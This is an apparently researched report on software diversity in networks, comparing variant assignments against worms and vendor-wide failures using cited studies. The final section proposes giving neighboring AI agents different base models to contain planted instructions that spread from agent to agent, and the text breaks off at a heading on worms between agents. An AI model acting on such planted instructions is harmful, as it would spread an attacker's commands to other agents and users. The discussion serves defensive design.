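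This can happen because the solver minimizes similarity over the whole network and does not account for how long an attack takes to reach a particular target. It may leave two matching hosts on an important route if doing so reduces similarity more elsewhere. With four hosts fixed, for example, c1 and c2 both run Internet Explorer 10, so an exploit for that browser passes between them with certainty. A planner who knows which machines matter most could give more weight to the edges leading to them, then simulate the resulting assignment before installing it.

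A separate test on an artificial network of 30 hosts suggests that a moderate number of constraints need not be so damaging. Li and colleagues deliberately chose constraints that conflicted with the optimized assignment. Ten of them raised the chance of reaching the target by about 13%, but fifteen raised it by nearly 90%. Increasing the number of products for each service from three to seven reduced the chance to about an eighth.

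The solver is fast enough for large organizations. On an ordinary desktop computer, it took 7.3 seconds for random networks of 10,000 hosts with three links and three services per host. In another test, with 6,000 hosts, about 240,000 edges and 30 services per host, it took a little over three minutes. A planner can therefore rerun the solver whenever the network changes, although reinstalling software would take far longer than calculating a new plan. The times don't measure how close the solver's assignments are to the best possible.

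In the 2020 version of their work, Li and colleagues add that future tests should consider attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the network's configuration. This matters especially for a central plan, because an attacker who obtains the plan learns which products run on every host and can look for the route along which they are most similar.

The epidemic threshold, which *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* uses, can also test an assignment of partly similar products. It would catch a problem that total similarity misses, because an assignment can have fewer matching neighbors overall and still let a much slower infection persist, as in the hub with 100 groups.

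### Changing the links instead

A planner can also leave the software in place and change which hosts are connected. The method in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) first removes every link between hosts with the same variant. It then estimates each host's exposure to attack through its neighbors, and uses these estimates to decide which further links to remove or which new ones to add. The aim is to limit infection while keeping as many healthy hosts as possible in one connected group.

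Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on a dense network of Facebook contacts, a medium-density network of Enron e-mails, and a sparse map of the internet. They compared their method with a simple form of recoloring, in which each host switches to the variant least common among its neighbors. On the dense and medium networks, the best version of their method left fewer hosts infected and a larger healthy group than recoloring did. On the sparse network, all the methods left similar numbers of hosts infected.

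Much of the gain on the dense network came from having fewer links. The best setting removed 60% of the links that remained after the initial cut. If five variants were placed at random, that would leave about 32% of the original links. When the method added back as many links as it had first removed, it did no better than leaving the dense network unchanged. On the medium network, choosing better links helped even when the number of links stayed the same.

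The simulated attack was also unusually hard for recoloring to stop. Between 10% and 30% of hosts started as attackers, and an attacker that broke into a host could then exploit that host's variant elsewhere. Hosts in the Enron network have about 16 neighbors on average, so with 20% attackers, a typical host starts next to about three of them. Changing the host's variant cannot protect it for long if those attackers already run different variants or soon learn to exploit them. Recoloring did about as well as no defense on the dense and medium networks, but this is weak evidence of how a carefully planned assignment would do against a worm with one exploit.

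Removing links is practical only where the network can do without them. Zhang and colleagues count two devices as connected if they share a key for secure communication, not merely if they can receive each other's radio signals. A central controller can change such connections quickly, but a worm might still cross a removed link if the receiving device processes messages from senders without a key. They measure connectivity by the size of the largest healthy group, which does not reflect the loss of a link that two particular hosts need if a longer route still joins them.

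More recent work uses optimization during an outbreak to choose which links to cut or where to apply patches. In *Towards Quantum Optimised Malware Containment* (2026), the planner knows which devices are infected and must decide which connections to shut down. Each connection has a probability of carrying the malware and a value for normal operations, and an adjustable setting determines how much disruption the planner will accept. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) treats containment as dividing the graph on a limited budget when patches arrive late. Both approaches can respond to an infection that has already begun, whereas variants help only if they are in place before the worm arrives.

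## Keeping the network connected when one variant fails

The assignments so far are meant to stop an exploit that passes from neighbor to neighbor. But a single fault can also stop every copy of a program at about the same time, wherever the copies are. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. An attacker who can send a crafted packet to any router could likewise disable every router with a particular flaw. In *How to build a sovereign network?*, Janardhanan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call the loss of all equipment from one supplier a manufacturer failure, and they count political bans among its causes. Governments have already banned some router vendors, as Albakour and Beverly (2023) note in *Illuminating Router Vendor Diversity Within Providers and Along Network Paths*.

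Such a failure can spread without edges, so giving neighbors different variants does not contain it. The defender wants the machines that still work to be able to reach one another.

### Two aims on one ring

On the six-host ring, the best assignment against a worm is a poor one for keeping the network connected when one variant fails. The table compares the two aims, assuming the worm has one exploit and the failure stops every host running one variant.

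| Assignment | Most hosts the worm can infect | Largest connected group after the worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B | 1 | 1 |
| A A B B A B | 2 | 2 |
| A A A B B B | 3 | 3 |
| A A A A A A | 6 | 0 |

If A fails on the alternating ring, the three B hosts still work, but each loses both its neighbors. Under A A A B B B, the three B hosts sit in a row, so they can still communicate with each other.

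With two variants, A and B, limiting the spread of a worm is directly opposed to keeping the network connected after a faulty update. If A fails, the surviving hosts all run B, so any connected group of survivors is a same-variant component. Larger components keep more survivors connected, but they also let a worm that exploits B reach more hosts.

The conflict disappears if the attack has to travel along the links. In the packet attack that Ai and colleagues model, a router relays the packet to its neighbors before it stops responding. On the alternating ring, this attack stops only the router where it starts, and the other five can still reach one another. On the ring ordered A A A B B B, it stops three routers. Alternating variants is therefore better against a disabling attack that moves link by link, but worse against a fault that stops every copy of a variant at once.

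### Measuring what survives

Caballero and colleagues studied the second kind of fault in networks of routers. In their model, a color failure disables every router running a particular implementation. They contrast this with O'Donnell and Sethu's problem, in which malware spreads only between neighbors.

To measure the damage, they delete all the failed routers' links but still count those routers as part of the network. If one of three routers fails and the other two remain linked, the largest connected group contains two thirds of the network. Leaving the failed router out of the count would give 100%, as if the failure had done no harm.

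This choice also rules out the useless solution of running the same variant on every node. Pintér and Varga (2025), in *Color-avoiding connected colorings and orientations*, study colorings that keep a graph connected after any one color disappears. If the only requirement is that the surviving nodes stay connected, a single color is enough for any connected graph, because removing that color leaves no nodes to disconnect.

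Caballero and colleagues measure connectivity in two ways, by the share of all routers in the largest connected group and by the share of router pairs that can still reach each other. If *f*ᵢ is the connectivity that remains after variant *i* fails, then for *k* variants

average robustness = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ) / *k*,

and minimum robustness is the smallest *f*ᵢ.

An assignment can have a high average even if the failure of one variant would leave most of the network disconnected or down. In one example on the Abilene research network, the largest connected group contains 82% of the routers if the less common variant fails, but only 18% if the other does. An even split of the routers could not raise the average above the current 50%, but it could raise the minimum from 18% to nearly 50%.

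Each router fails with exactly one of the *k* variants, so the share of routers that survive a failure averages 1 − 1/*k* across the variants. Neither the average nor the minimum share in the largest group can exceed this value. A network in which every router links directly to every other reaches this average under any assignment, and Caballero and colleagues use such a network as their benchmark. A good assignment brings a real network close to this benchmark by keeping a failure from cutting off many routers besides those that run the failed variant.

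### Regions do better than scattered variants

Finding the best assignment is again computationally hard, so Caballero and colleagues tried ten faster algorithms, which fall into five families.

| Family | Method | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Each router draws a variant by lot | 1 |
| Importance | Rank the routers by their links or by the shortest paths that cross them, then deal out the variants in turn | 4 |
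| Redundancy | Give different variants to each router and its closest substitute, the router that shares most of its neighbors | 2 |
| Region | Divide the network into regions and use one variant in each | 2 |
| Role | Assign variants separately to backbone routers, which carry traffic across the network, and access routers, which connect customers | 1 |

In tests on maps of real networks, including Sprint's, with 2 to 20 variants, the region algorithms had the best average robustness of the first four families. The importance and redundancy algorithms did about as well as random placement, although they use much more information about the network. They spread each variant throughout the map, so one failure breaks routes across the network. When a region fails, most routes between other places can avoid it.

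The regions also need to be similar in size. On the Sprint map of 604 routers, an algorithm based on natural clusters gave one variant to 58 routers and the other to 546. If the more common variant failed, fewer than 1% of router pairs could still reach each other. An algorithm designed to produce equal regions split the routers into groups of 309 and 295, which left about 25% of pairs connected after either failure. Averaged over the two possible failures, the clustering algorithm still kept more pairs connected (41.3%), because losing the 58 routers did little damage.

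Each region should also be in one piece. With five variants on a large provider's network, the equal-size algorithm split one region into two separate parts, and the minimum robustness dropped. When a split region fails, it can cut off other regions that connect through it. Caballero and colleagues' remedy was to rerun the algorithm and let the region sizes differ slightly more. Rerunning it is practical because coloring and testing a map of 960 routers took only a few seconds.

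Even when the routers running a variant form a single connected region, losing that region can split the network. If six routers in a row are assigned A A B B C C, a failure of B cuts off both A routers from both C routers. If the same routers form a ring, traffic between A and C can go the other way around. Abilene, which has few alternative routes, often did worse than the other networks in the tests.

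### Different variants on parallel routes

Janardhanan and colleagues describe this problem with minimal cut sets. A cut set for two nodes is a set of other nodes whose loss would separate them, and it is minimal if every node in it is necessary. Their rule is to use as many manufacturers as possible within each minimal cut set. They also point out that a path through several manufacturers' equipment fails if any one manufacturer's equipment fails.

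On the six-host ring, for example, traffic between hosts 1 and 4 can pass through hosts 2 and 3 or through hosts 6 and 5. If hosts 2 and 3 run A while 5 and 6 run B, the failure of one variant leaves the other route open. On the alternating ring, each route contains one A host and one B host, so the failure of either variant blocks both routes. Long stretches of one variant can therefore help, because variants should match along each route and differ between parallel routes.

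Pintér and Varga require that when one color fails, every pair of nodes still has a path with no node of that color in between. They treat the two end nodes as safe. They prove that a coloring can meet this requirement only if the network would stay connected after losing any one node. Even then, deciding whether two colors are enough is NP-hard.

### Eight variants on a provider's network

Caballero and colleagues compared the existing assignment of the large provider in their study with two others that also used eight implementations, the number the provider already had. The table shows the share of all routers in the largest connected group.

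| Assignment | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.713 | 0.055 |
| Equal regions | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Separate variants for backbone and access routers | 0.855 | 0.760 |

The existing assignment did worst when one of the two backbone implementations failed, leaving only 5.5% of the routers in the largest group that could still communicate. Two implementations can be enough for this backbone, but the provider had not distributed them in a way that kept the rest of the network connected. With equal regions, the largest group contained an average of 0.875 of the routers, which matches the upper limit for eight variants, 1 − 1/8. Almost every router that survived a failure therefore stayed in that group.

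Part of this improvement comes from making the variants equally common. Two implementations ran on more than 90% of the routers, so the more common one ran on at least 45%. If it failed, at most 55% of the routers would still work, wherever the provider had placed it. Better placement alone could have raised the worst case from 0.055 to at most 0.55. Any further improvement required changing how many routers ran each implementation.

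The result for equal regions also assumes that any router can run any implementation, which is unrealistic in a large provider's network. The role algorithm keeps the two backbone implementations on the backbone and the other six on the access routers. If two backbone routers have exactly the same neighbors, it gives them different variants so one can take over if the other fails. It divides the rest of the backbone into regions. The worst case falls to 0.760, still almost 14 times the existing figure.

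The provider would not need all eight implementations. With two for the backbone and three for access routers, at least half the routers stay connected in the worst case and at least three quarters on average. In the later conference version of the study, Caballero and colleagues argue that operators running several implementations already pay much of the cost of diversity, such as staff training, so redistributing those implementations could be relatively cheap, but they had no cost data to test this.

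### The Diversity Assignment Problem

Treating every failure equally makes sense if the defender doesn't know which variant is most likely to fail. In *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes*, Newell, Obenshain and colleagues (2013) instead give each variant a probability that an attacker will compromise it within a certain period. In their model, a successful attack takes over every router that runs the variant, and attacks on different variants succeed or fail independently.

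The routers carry messages between clients, which don't relay messages themselves. Two clients are connected if a path of uncompromised routers joins them. The Diversity Assignment Problem is to choose the variant on each router so as to maximize the expected client connectivity,

Σ P(*c*) × *f*(*c*),

where the sum runs over every possible set *c* of compromised variants. P(*c*) is the probability that the attacker compromises exactly those variants, and *f*(*c*) is the share of client pairs that remain connected.

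In an example with three clients, the attacker compromises variant A with probability 0.1 and variant B with probability 0.15. The table compares two assignments on the same network.

| Compromised variants | Probability | Pairs connected, first assignment | Pairs connected, second assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Only A | 0.085 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Only B | 0.135 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
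| Both | 0.015 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Expected client connectivity | | 0.838 | 0.957 |

The second assignment connects all three clients through the safer variant, A, alone. It connects only two pairs of clients through B, which is more likely to fail.

Newell and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with two or more variants. To solve moderately sized cases exactly, they write it as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. For each router and variant, a variable is 1 if the router runs that variant and 0 if it doesn't, and each router must run exactly one variant.

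The program counts connected clients by sending an imaginary flow through the network. One client at a time acts as the source, and every other client can absorb at most one unit. All flow entering a router must leave it, and none can pass through a compromised router. The largest possible flow therefore equals the number of clients the source can reach. With ten clients and three variants, there are 10 × 2³ = 80 flows, one for each source and each set of compromised variants. The solver chooses the variants and the flows together, weighting each flow by its probability.

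For larger networks, Newell and colleagues offer a greedy method. For every pair of clients and every variant, it finds the fewest unassigned routers that would have to run that variant to connect the pair. It then makes the assignment with the largest gain in expected connectivity per router, and repeats. Assignments that use few routers leave more free to build routes from the other variants.

### Twenty data centers

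The main test used a map of 20 data centers around the world, based on a cloud company's network. Ten clients each had links to three of the centers. Newell and colleagues assumed that an attacker would compromise the three available variants with probabilities of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Assignment | Expected client connectivity |
|---|---|
| Best variant everywhere | 0.900 |
| Optimal, two variants | 0.985 |
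| Optimal, three variants | 0.997 |
| Greedy, three variants | 0.992 |
| Random, three variants: median of 100,000 | 0.937 |
| Random, three variants: range | 0.751 to 0.988 |

The third variant improves the network although it is the easiest to compromise. In the optimal assignment, each variant can connect all ten clients on its own. Clients therefore lose contact only if the attacker compromises all three, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003. With only the first two variants, the probability is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, so adding the third cuts the risk to a fifth. Three links per client help make this possible. A client with one link would lose contact whenever the attacker compromised the variant at the other end.

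The gain depends heavily on the variants failing independently. If there is also a 1% chance that the attacker finds a flaw common to all three variants, the best possible connectivity falls from 0.997 to 0.987, and the risk of losing contact rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. Newell and colleagues write that their results still hold if compromises are not strongly correlated. The best assignment may stay the same, but even a small common risk can outweigh the benefit of a third variant. Janardhanan and colleagues cite one shared flaw, a backdoor recorded in 2013 that gave attackers access to routers from D-Link, Alpha Networks and Planex.

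Newell and colleagues judge random placement more harshly than these results justify, writing that it does rather poorly and in many cases worse than using the best single variant everywhere. Most of the 100,000 random assignments beat the best single variant, and the median assignment reduced the average risk of losing contact from 10% to 6.3%. Some assignments did very badly, and the lowest result was below the 0.8 that the weakest variant would achieve alone. In the 2015 version of the work, they limit their statement about poor random assignments to this one network.

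Planning improves on random placement much more clearly than random placement improves on a single variant. The optimal assignment reduces the risk to 0.3%, about a twentieth of the random median and a quarter of the best random draw. The greedy assignment also beats all 100,000 draws. It is worse than the optimal assignment only because two clients lose contact with the rest if only the third variant survives. The greedy assignment took 0.38 seconds to compute, and the optimal one took more than six minutes.

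The exact method soon becomes too slow. Janardhanan and colleagues ran it on a 28-node European network. It took five hours with four manufacturers and had not finished after eight hours with five. Their program, which maximizes the variety within the least varied cut set, took about two minutes with five manufacturers. In their tests on four networks, Newell and colleagues' method kept many pairs connected on average but did worse in the worst case. This fits its objective, which allows a severe loss in one scenario if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

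### When the network or the requirement changes

Newell and colleagues also consider networks that grow. Solving the whole problem again after each addition could require new software on many existing routers, so an online version keeps their variants fixed and chooses variants only for the new routers. Usually only a few routers are added at once, so an exact solution is easy to find. With five new routers and three variants, for example, there are only 243 possible assignments.

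The test started with 8 of the 20 data centers and added the rest one, two or four at a time, in 30 different orders. The online version's average connectivity was always at least 95% of what a complete reassignment would have achieved. Adding centers one at a time instead of four at a time never reduced connectivity by more than about 1%.

A loss of 5% is still substantial for a network that must rarely fail. If a complete reassignment kept 99% of client pairs connected, keeping 95% as many would leave about 94% connected and raise the share of broken connections from 1% to 6%. The gap was widest partway through the network's growth and narrowed toward the end, since a well-connected network has more good assignments.

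Some applications don't need every pair of clients to stay in contact. In Byzantine fault tolerance, several copies of a service keep agreeing on results even if some are faulty or malicious. Newell and colleagues give an example in which at least eight of ten copies must be able to communicate. They used four links per client and added a fourth variant with a 0.25 chance of compromise.

| Objective | Chance that eight copies can communicate | Expected client connectivity |
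|---|---|---|
| Expected client connectivity | 0.997 | 0.9975 |
| Eight copies in contact | 0.99925 | 0.9806 |

Optimizing the assignment for the application instead of the general measure cuts the application's chance of being interrupted from 0.3% to 0.075%. It does this by giving up some connections that the application can manage without.

### When both threats matter

If an exploit can reach any router directly, the damage is limited only by the share of routers running the variant it targets. A defender then loses nothing by using regions, and has a better chance of keeping the remaining routers connected.

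The choice is harder if a worm moves only along links but a bad update could also stop every copy of a variant. A region where every router runs the same variant gives the worm a large connected area to spread through. Newell and colleagues' assignments can also help the worm, because clients attached to different routers often need a chain of routers running the same variant to stay in contact through it, and the worm can follow that chain.

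More links and a third variant can remove the conflict. Suppose each host on the six-host ring also links to the hosts two places away. The assignment A B C A B C is then a proper coloring, since hosts with the same variant are three places apart. If A fails, the four remaining hosts stay connected through the extra links. On the original ring, the same failure would split them into two pairs.

For variants placed at random on a large random graph, both aims set limits on the average number of neighbors, *d*. With *k* equally common variants, a worm with one exploit has no large connected group of hosts to infect if *d* is at most *k*. Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2015), in *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks*, show that a large group of hosts can stay in contact whichever variant fails if *d* is above *k*/(*k* − 1). With four variants, any *d* between 1.33 and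 4 meets both aims. With two variants, *d* would have to be both above 2 and at most 2, the same conflict as on the ring.

Even within that range, some hosts lose contact with the main group. With four variants and an average of 3.5 neighbors, about 3% of all hosts are outside the main group before a failure, and about 9% of the surviving hosts are outside it afterward. A host with a single link always loses contact when its neighbor's variant fails, however many variants the network has. Krause and colleagues found that when a variant fails, networks with heavy-tailed degree distributions do worse than random graphs with the same average degree, although they usually withstand random failures better.

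Yang and colleagues' four-variant pattern of cells for sensor networks can also serve both aims. If the sensors are dense and in the right cells, the pattern confines a worm to one cell, and when every A sensor fails, the B, C and D cells still form one connected area across the map.

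## Attackers with several exploits, and the cost of running several programs

A good assignment can confine a worm with one exploit to a few hosts, but a worm with exploits for several variants, such as A and B, can also cross the edges between A hosts and B hosts. To test an assignment against such a worm, a defender can relabel the variants the worm can exploit as a single color and measure the largest component again. With 20 variants, there are only 190 pairs to test.

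Combining the exploits in one worm makes them more dangerous. On the alternating six-host ring, two worms with one exploit each infect only the hosts where they start, while one worm with both exploits infects all six.

### Random placement against several exploits

If *k* equally common variants are placed at random, a worm with *j* exploits can infect *j*/*k* of the hosts. The component formula still applies, with *j*/*k* in place of 1/*k*, so each infected host infects *bj*/*k* others on average. Containing a worm with *j* exploits therefore takes about *j* times as many variants as containing a worm with one.

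On the random graph with mean degree 15, *b* is 15. With 20 variants, one exploit gives 15/20 = 0.75, and the worm infects about four hosts on average, including the first, before it runs out of neighbors it can infect. Two exploits give 30/20 = 1.5, so a large component forms with about 58% of the vulnerable hosts. In a network of 1,000 hosts, the second exploit doubles the number of vulnerable hosts from 50 to 100, but the number the worm infects rises from about 4 to about 58 if it starts in the large component. Containing two exploits would take about 30 variants.

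The advantage of coloring over random placement shrinks with each additional exploit. In a proper coloring, all *d* neighbors of an infected host run the other *k* − 1 variants. If those variants are spread evenly, a worm with *j* exploits can infect *d*(*j* − 1)/(*k* − 1) of the neighbors, compared with *dj*/*k* under random placement. The table applies this to ten variants and mean degree 15, where Garcia-Lebron and colleagues' procedure came very close to a proper coloring. The shares for the coloring are estimates that assume the open edges are random.

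| Exploits | Open neighbors, random placement | Hosts in large component | Open neighbors, proper coloring | Hosts in large component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 19% | 1.7 | 14% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 30% | 3.3 | 29% |

The coloring stops a worm with one exploit at its first host. Against two exploits it reduces the large component by about a quarter, and against three it makes almost no difference.

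Attackers need fewer exploits when a few programs run on most of the machines. Caballero and colleagues studied an internet provider with eight router implementations, where exploits for the two most common would have covered over 90% of the routers.

### Two exploits on a map of cells

Yang and colleagues' cell-coloring scheme for sensors can fail in two different ways. In a 10-by-10 grid of cells where rows of A B A B alternate with rows of C D C D, each variant fills 25 cells. A worm with one exploit stays in the cell where it starts, even if it can also cross between cells that touch at a corner.

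| Exploits for | Cells the worm can reach |
|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | 10 (one row) |
| A and C, or B and D | 10 (one column) |
| A and D, or B and C | 50 |
| Any three variants | 75 |

A and B cells alternate along a row, and the rows above and below contain only C and D, so a worm that exploits A and B cannot leave its row. A and D cells touch at their corners, so a worm that exploits those two can reach every A and D cell on the map. An attacker who picks two variants at random can reach 23 cells on average, but one who knows the pattern can choose a pair that reaches half the map.

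If two of the four variants are more likely than the others to share a flaw, the defender should alternate them along a row or column instead of having them meet at corners. An exploit for the shared flaw would then reach 10 cells instead of 50.

### When the variants differ in quality

These calculations treat all variants as equally secure. The simulations in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* instead give each program a probability of containing a flaw. The simulated company has three servers and 2,000 office computers, each with a browser, an e-mail client, a file-sharing program and a word processor. The model represents applications, library functions and operating-system functions separately, so an attacker can enter through a faulty library that an application calls. An attacker who takes over an operating system controls every application on it.

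Two of the experiments replace a program on about half the computers with an alternative of different quality.

| Change on half the computers | Compromised applications before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system with a 0.2 chance of a flaw → one with 0.4 | 36.9% | 45.1% |
| Browser with a 0.4 chance of a flaw → one with 0.2 | 40.8% | 38.9% |

In both cases, the mixed network did better than a network running only the worse program, but worse than one running only the better program. However, the attacker in these runs had an exploit for every flaw, which removes the main benefit of diversity. The results show how much worse a network does when a weak variant is added, but not how much protection a mixture gives against an attacker with few exploits.

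Another experiment compares one implementation of each program with ten of equal quality. If the attacker can exploit a fixed share of all flaws, the average damage is about the same. But a single extra exploit can cause a sudden jump in damage in the monoculture, while the damage rises gradually with ten implementations. For example, if one program has a 0.2 chance of a flaw, either every copy is vulnerable or none is. With ten independent programs of the same quality, a fifth of the copies are vulnerable on average, and the chance that all ten programs have a flaw is about one in ten million.

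Diversity reduces average damage when the attacker's supply of exploits is limited. When the attacker had two exploits for each program and each implementation had a 0.2 chance of a flaw, going from one implementation to ten brought no significant improvement, because ten implementations contain about two flaws and the attacker can exploit both. With 100 implementations there are about 20 flaws, and the attacker can still exploit only two. Most of the improvement came between 20 and 60 implementations, which is far more implementations than any defender could buy as separate products.

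Shared flaws weaken this protection. With ten implementations, the attacker did substantially more damage when half as many exploits were enough to cover all the flaws, except when the attacker already had every exploit. Assuming independent flaws therefore overstates protection, as measured by compromised machines, in every case but that one, although the paper concludes that it does not.

The paper also reports that diversifying applications, libraries and operating systems together reduced compromised applications by 39%, and that diversifying operating systems alone helped more than diversifying applications or libraries alone. But the diversified programs in this test had a 0.1 chance of a flaw, compared with 0.2 for the rest, and the attacker again had every exploit. Since ten implementations of equal quality made almost no difference against such an attacker, most of the 39% reduction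 probably comes from the programs having fewer flaws.

A regression on 568 simulated cases gave a similar result. For compromised applications, with each factor scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.73 for the share of flaws the attacker could exploit and −0.14 for the number of implementations. Strict limits on which system functions a program could call did the most to protect operating systems. Several of the factors were correlated, so the coefficients are only a rough guide to each factor's effect.

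The simulations provide little evidence about placement. All the e-mail clients in the company can contact one another, so their graph is complete, and no coloring algorithm could have done better than an equal random split against a worm that spreads through them.

Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, simulated defenders who change variants over time. Changing variants in response to detected attacks slowed the attacker most, but this strategy works only if the defender notices the attack. Scheduled changes improved security only if the defender replaced many programs often, at a high operating cost. Chen and colleagues caution that these findings may depend on their settings.

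### What each extra program costs

Staff have to track and patch the flaws in every program the network runs. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objects that adding a second desktop system means watching for vulnerabilities in both. The extra work is greatest for the variants that share the fewest flaws, which are also the pairs that protect the network best. By Li and colleagues' counts, a company that runs Windows 10 adds only a third to its list of flaws by also running Windows 8.1, but Chrome and Firefox share so few flaws that a company running both has to track almost the full list for each.

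In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) expects that running half Windows and half Linux would cost a company less than twice as much as running one system, because some of the expertise overlaps. But the company would lose the savings from everyone using the same software and configuration. This partial retreat is more notable because Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six other specialists.

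Running more programs also creates more chances to misconfigure one. CSF Tools' *SC-29* reproduces a US government security guideline that recommends diverse technologies but warns that the added complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that incompatible components can disrupt a service enough to make the system fail.

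The need to exchange data limits how different the programs can be. Schneier points out that computers on the internet must all use standards such as TCP/IP, HTML and PDF. Separate implementations of a standard may not share the same programming mistakes, but a flaw in the standard itself affects them all.

Many kinds of software also have few alternatives to buy. Bradner (2004) calculated that ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about 10% of an organization at risk from one attack, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three for personal computers. With three variants placed at random on the graph with mean degree 15, a worm with one exploit can still reach a third of the hosts. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) observe in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* that separately designed software is often too expensive outside critical systems, so commissioning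 new variants is rarely a solution.

### The case for one well-kept program

Schneier argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to require nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports that a workshop on the decision recommended going ahead, mainly because experts could prepare one configuration carefully. This would prevent attacks that exploit mistakes administrators or users make when setting up their machines. The participants believed that such attacks were the most common kind, but they had no data to confirm it.

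Running several programs also gives an attacker more ways in. Suppose the variants are equally common and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of obtaining a working exploit for each.

| Variants | Chance of an exploit for at least one | Chance of exploits for all | Expected share of hosts open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 10% |
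| 10 | 65% | one in ten billion | 10% |

Running four variants makes an attacker more than three times as likely to break into at least one host, but very unlikely to take over every host. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much an attacker gains from the first machine. Schneider warns that machines within a protected group often accept requests from one another with few checks, so an attacker who controls one can take over the rest without another exploit. In such a group, diversity makes the network less secure. The workshop's remedy was to limit what each machine may do on the others.

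Machines that run the same program can also differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings. Schneier notes that, because of these differences, the Storm worm infected only between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Such differences lower the transmission probability, so a defender needs fewer variants to prevent a large component.

### The reply

Careful maintenance cannot fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Schneider expected attackers to exploit flaws in the software itself once secure configurations had closed the easier routes, and a monoculture is especially exposed to such flaws. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compares software monocultures with farmland that needs ever more energy and fertilizer. The comparison suggests that guarding a single program will also become more expensive, but it is not evidence of this.

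Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Every machine runs the same program, which staff can configure and patch as one product, but software randomizes details of each copy. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random memory addresses. An attack that depends on a fixed address will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Crashes are still a problem where the service must stay available, and an attacker may sometimes guess the right address.

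Coffman and Gearhart tested automated diversity on more than 100 small Unix programs, compiling 100 randomized variants. They counted how many gadgets, short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together, stayed at the same address across a group of variants. When the compiler only shuffled the order of functions, 26% of gadgets kept their addresses in groups of two variants and about 8% did in larger groups. With every other technique, fewer than 5% did in the larger groups. Many attacks need only 10 to 20 gadgets, so the remaining gadgets may sometimes be enough for an attack, but Coffman and Gearhart judged the techniques close to preventing such attacks outright.

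If a compiler can give every host its own variant, the defender has enough colors and doesn't need to decide which neighbors should differ. However, randomized copies still share flaws in the program's logic. Placement therefore matters mainly for flaws that randomization cannot disrupt. To protect against those, the defender needs separately written programs and must bear the costs of running them.

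### Evidence from practice

The evidence that assigning variants based on what neighbors run works comes mostly from simulated outbreaks, though some of the graphs and flaw records are real. The simulated attacker usually has a fixed set of exploits and never adapts.

Organizations use diversity, but Chen and colleagues describe most of it as ad hoc. They cite one deliberate effort, the US Navy's RHIMES system, which introduces diversity into each of the controllers that run shipboard equipment. The National Security Agency's program for protecting classified data with commercial products requires two layers of encryption. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the two layers originally had to come from different vendors, but the agency now allows some solutions from a single manufacturer.

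The encryption rule resembles a proper coloring of two neighbors, since an attacker must get through both layers. Neither example involves assigning variants across a large network according to its links, or comparing real outbreaks with and without such an assignment. Coffman and Gearhart add that researchers have no accepted method for measuring the benefits of diversity, and that many security evaluations rest on argument instead of measurement. A defender can therefore estimate the extra staff and licenses fairly well, but not how much damage diversity will prevent.

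### If exploits become cheaper

The value of an assignment depends on how many exploits an attacker can afford. AI tools that find flaws and write working exploits could increase that number. If exploits cost half as much, the same budget buys twice as many, and a defender who places variants at random needs about twice as many variants to contain the worm. A randomizing compiler might produce that many, but there are too few different operating systems or routers on the market.

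Developers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer to exploit. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends partly on whether patches reach machines before attackers use the flaws, and running several programs can slow patching.

A worm with several exploits needs ones that work remotely, preferably without a user's help, against several of the network's variants at the same time. A rise in the number of known flaws would therefore not by itself show that such worms have become cheaper. The most useful figure for a defender would be the cost of a reliable exploit for each variant, including the second and third exploits that an attacker would need.

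## Placing different AI models along the links between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a trained language model, called the agent's base model, reads incoming text and chooses the next action, such as running a command, editing a file or writing to another agent. In an interaction graph, an edge joins two agents if one reads what the other writes. If base models take the place of software variants, coloring this graph means giving neighboring agents different base models.

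A planted instruction from an attacker, a mistake in one agent's work, or a false belief can spread along the edges without any bug in the agents' code. Language models act on text, and the same text may work on several models, or work on one model at the first attempt and fail at the second. An exploit for one software variant, by contrast, usually fails on another variant every time. The case for coloring agents depends on whether text that works on one model similarly tends to fail on others.

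There appears to be no published proposal to place models this way. The closest work, *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026), assigns models to the nodes of an agent graph, but its aim is good answers at low cost rather than containment. Evidence on containment has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

### How far worms spread between agents

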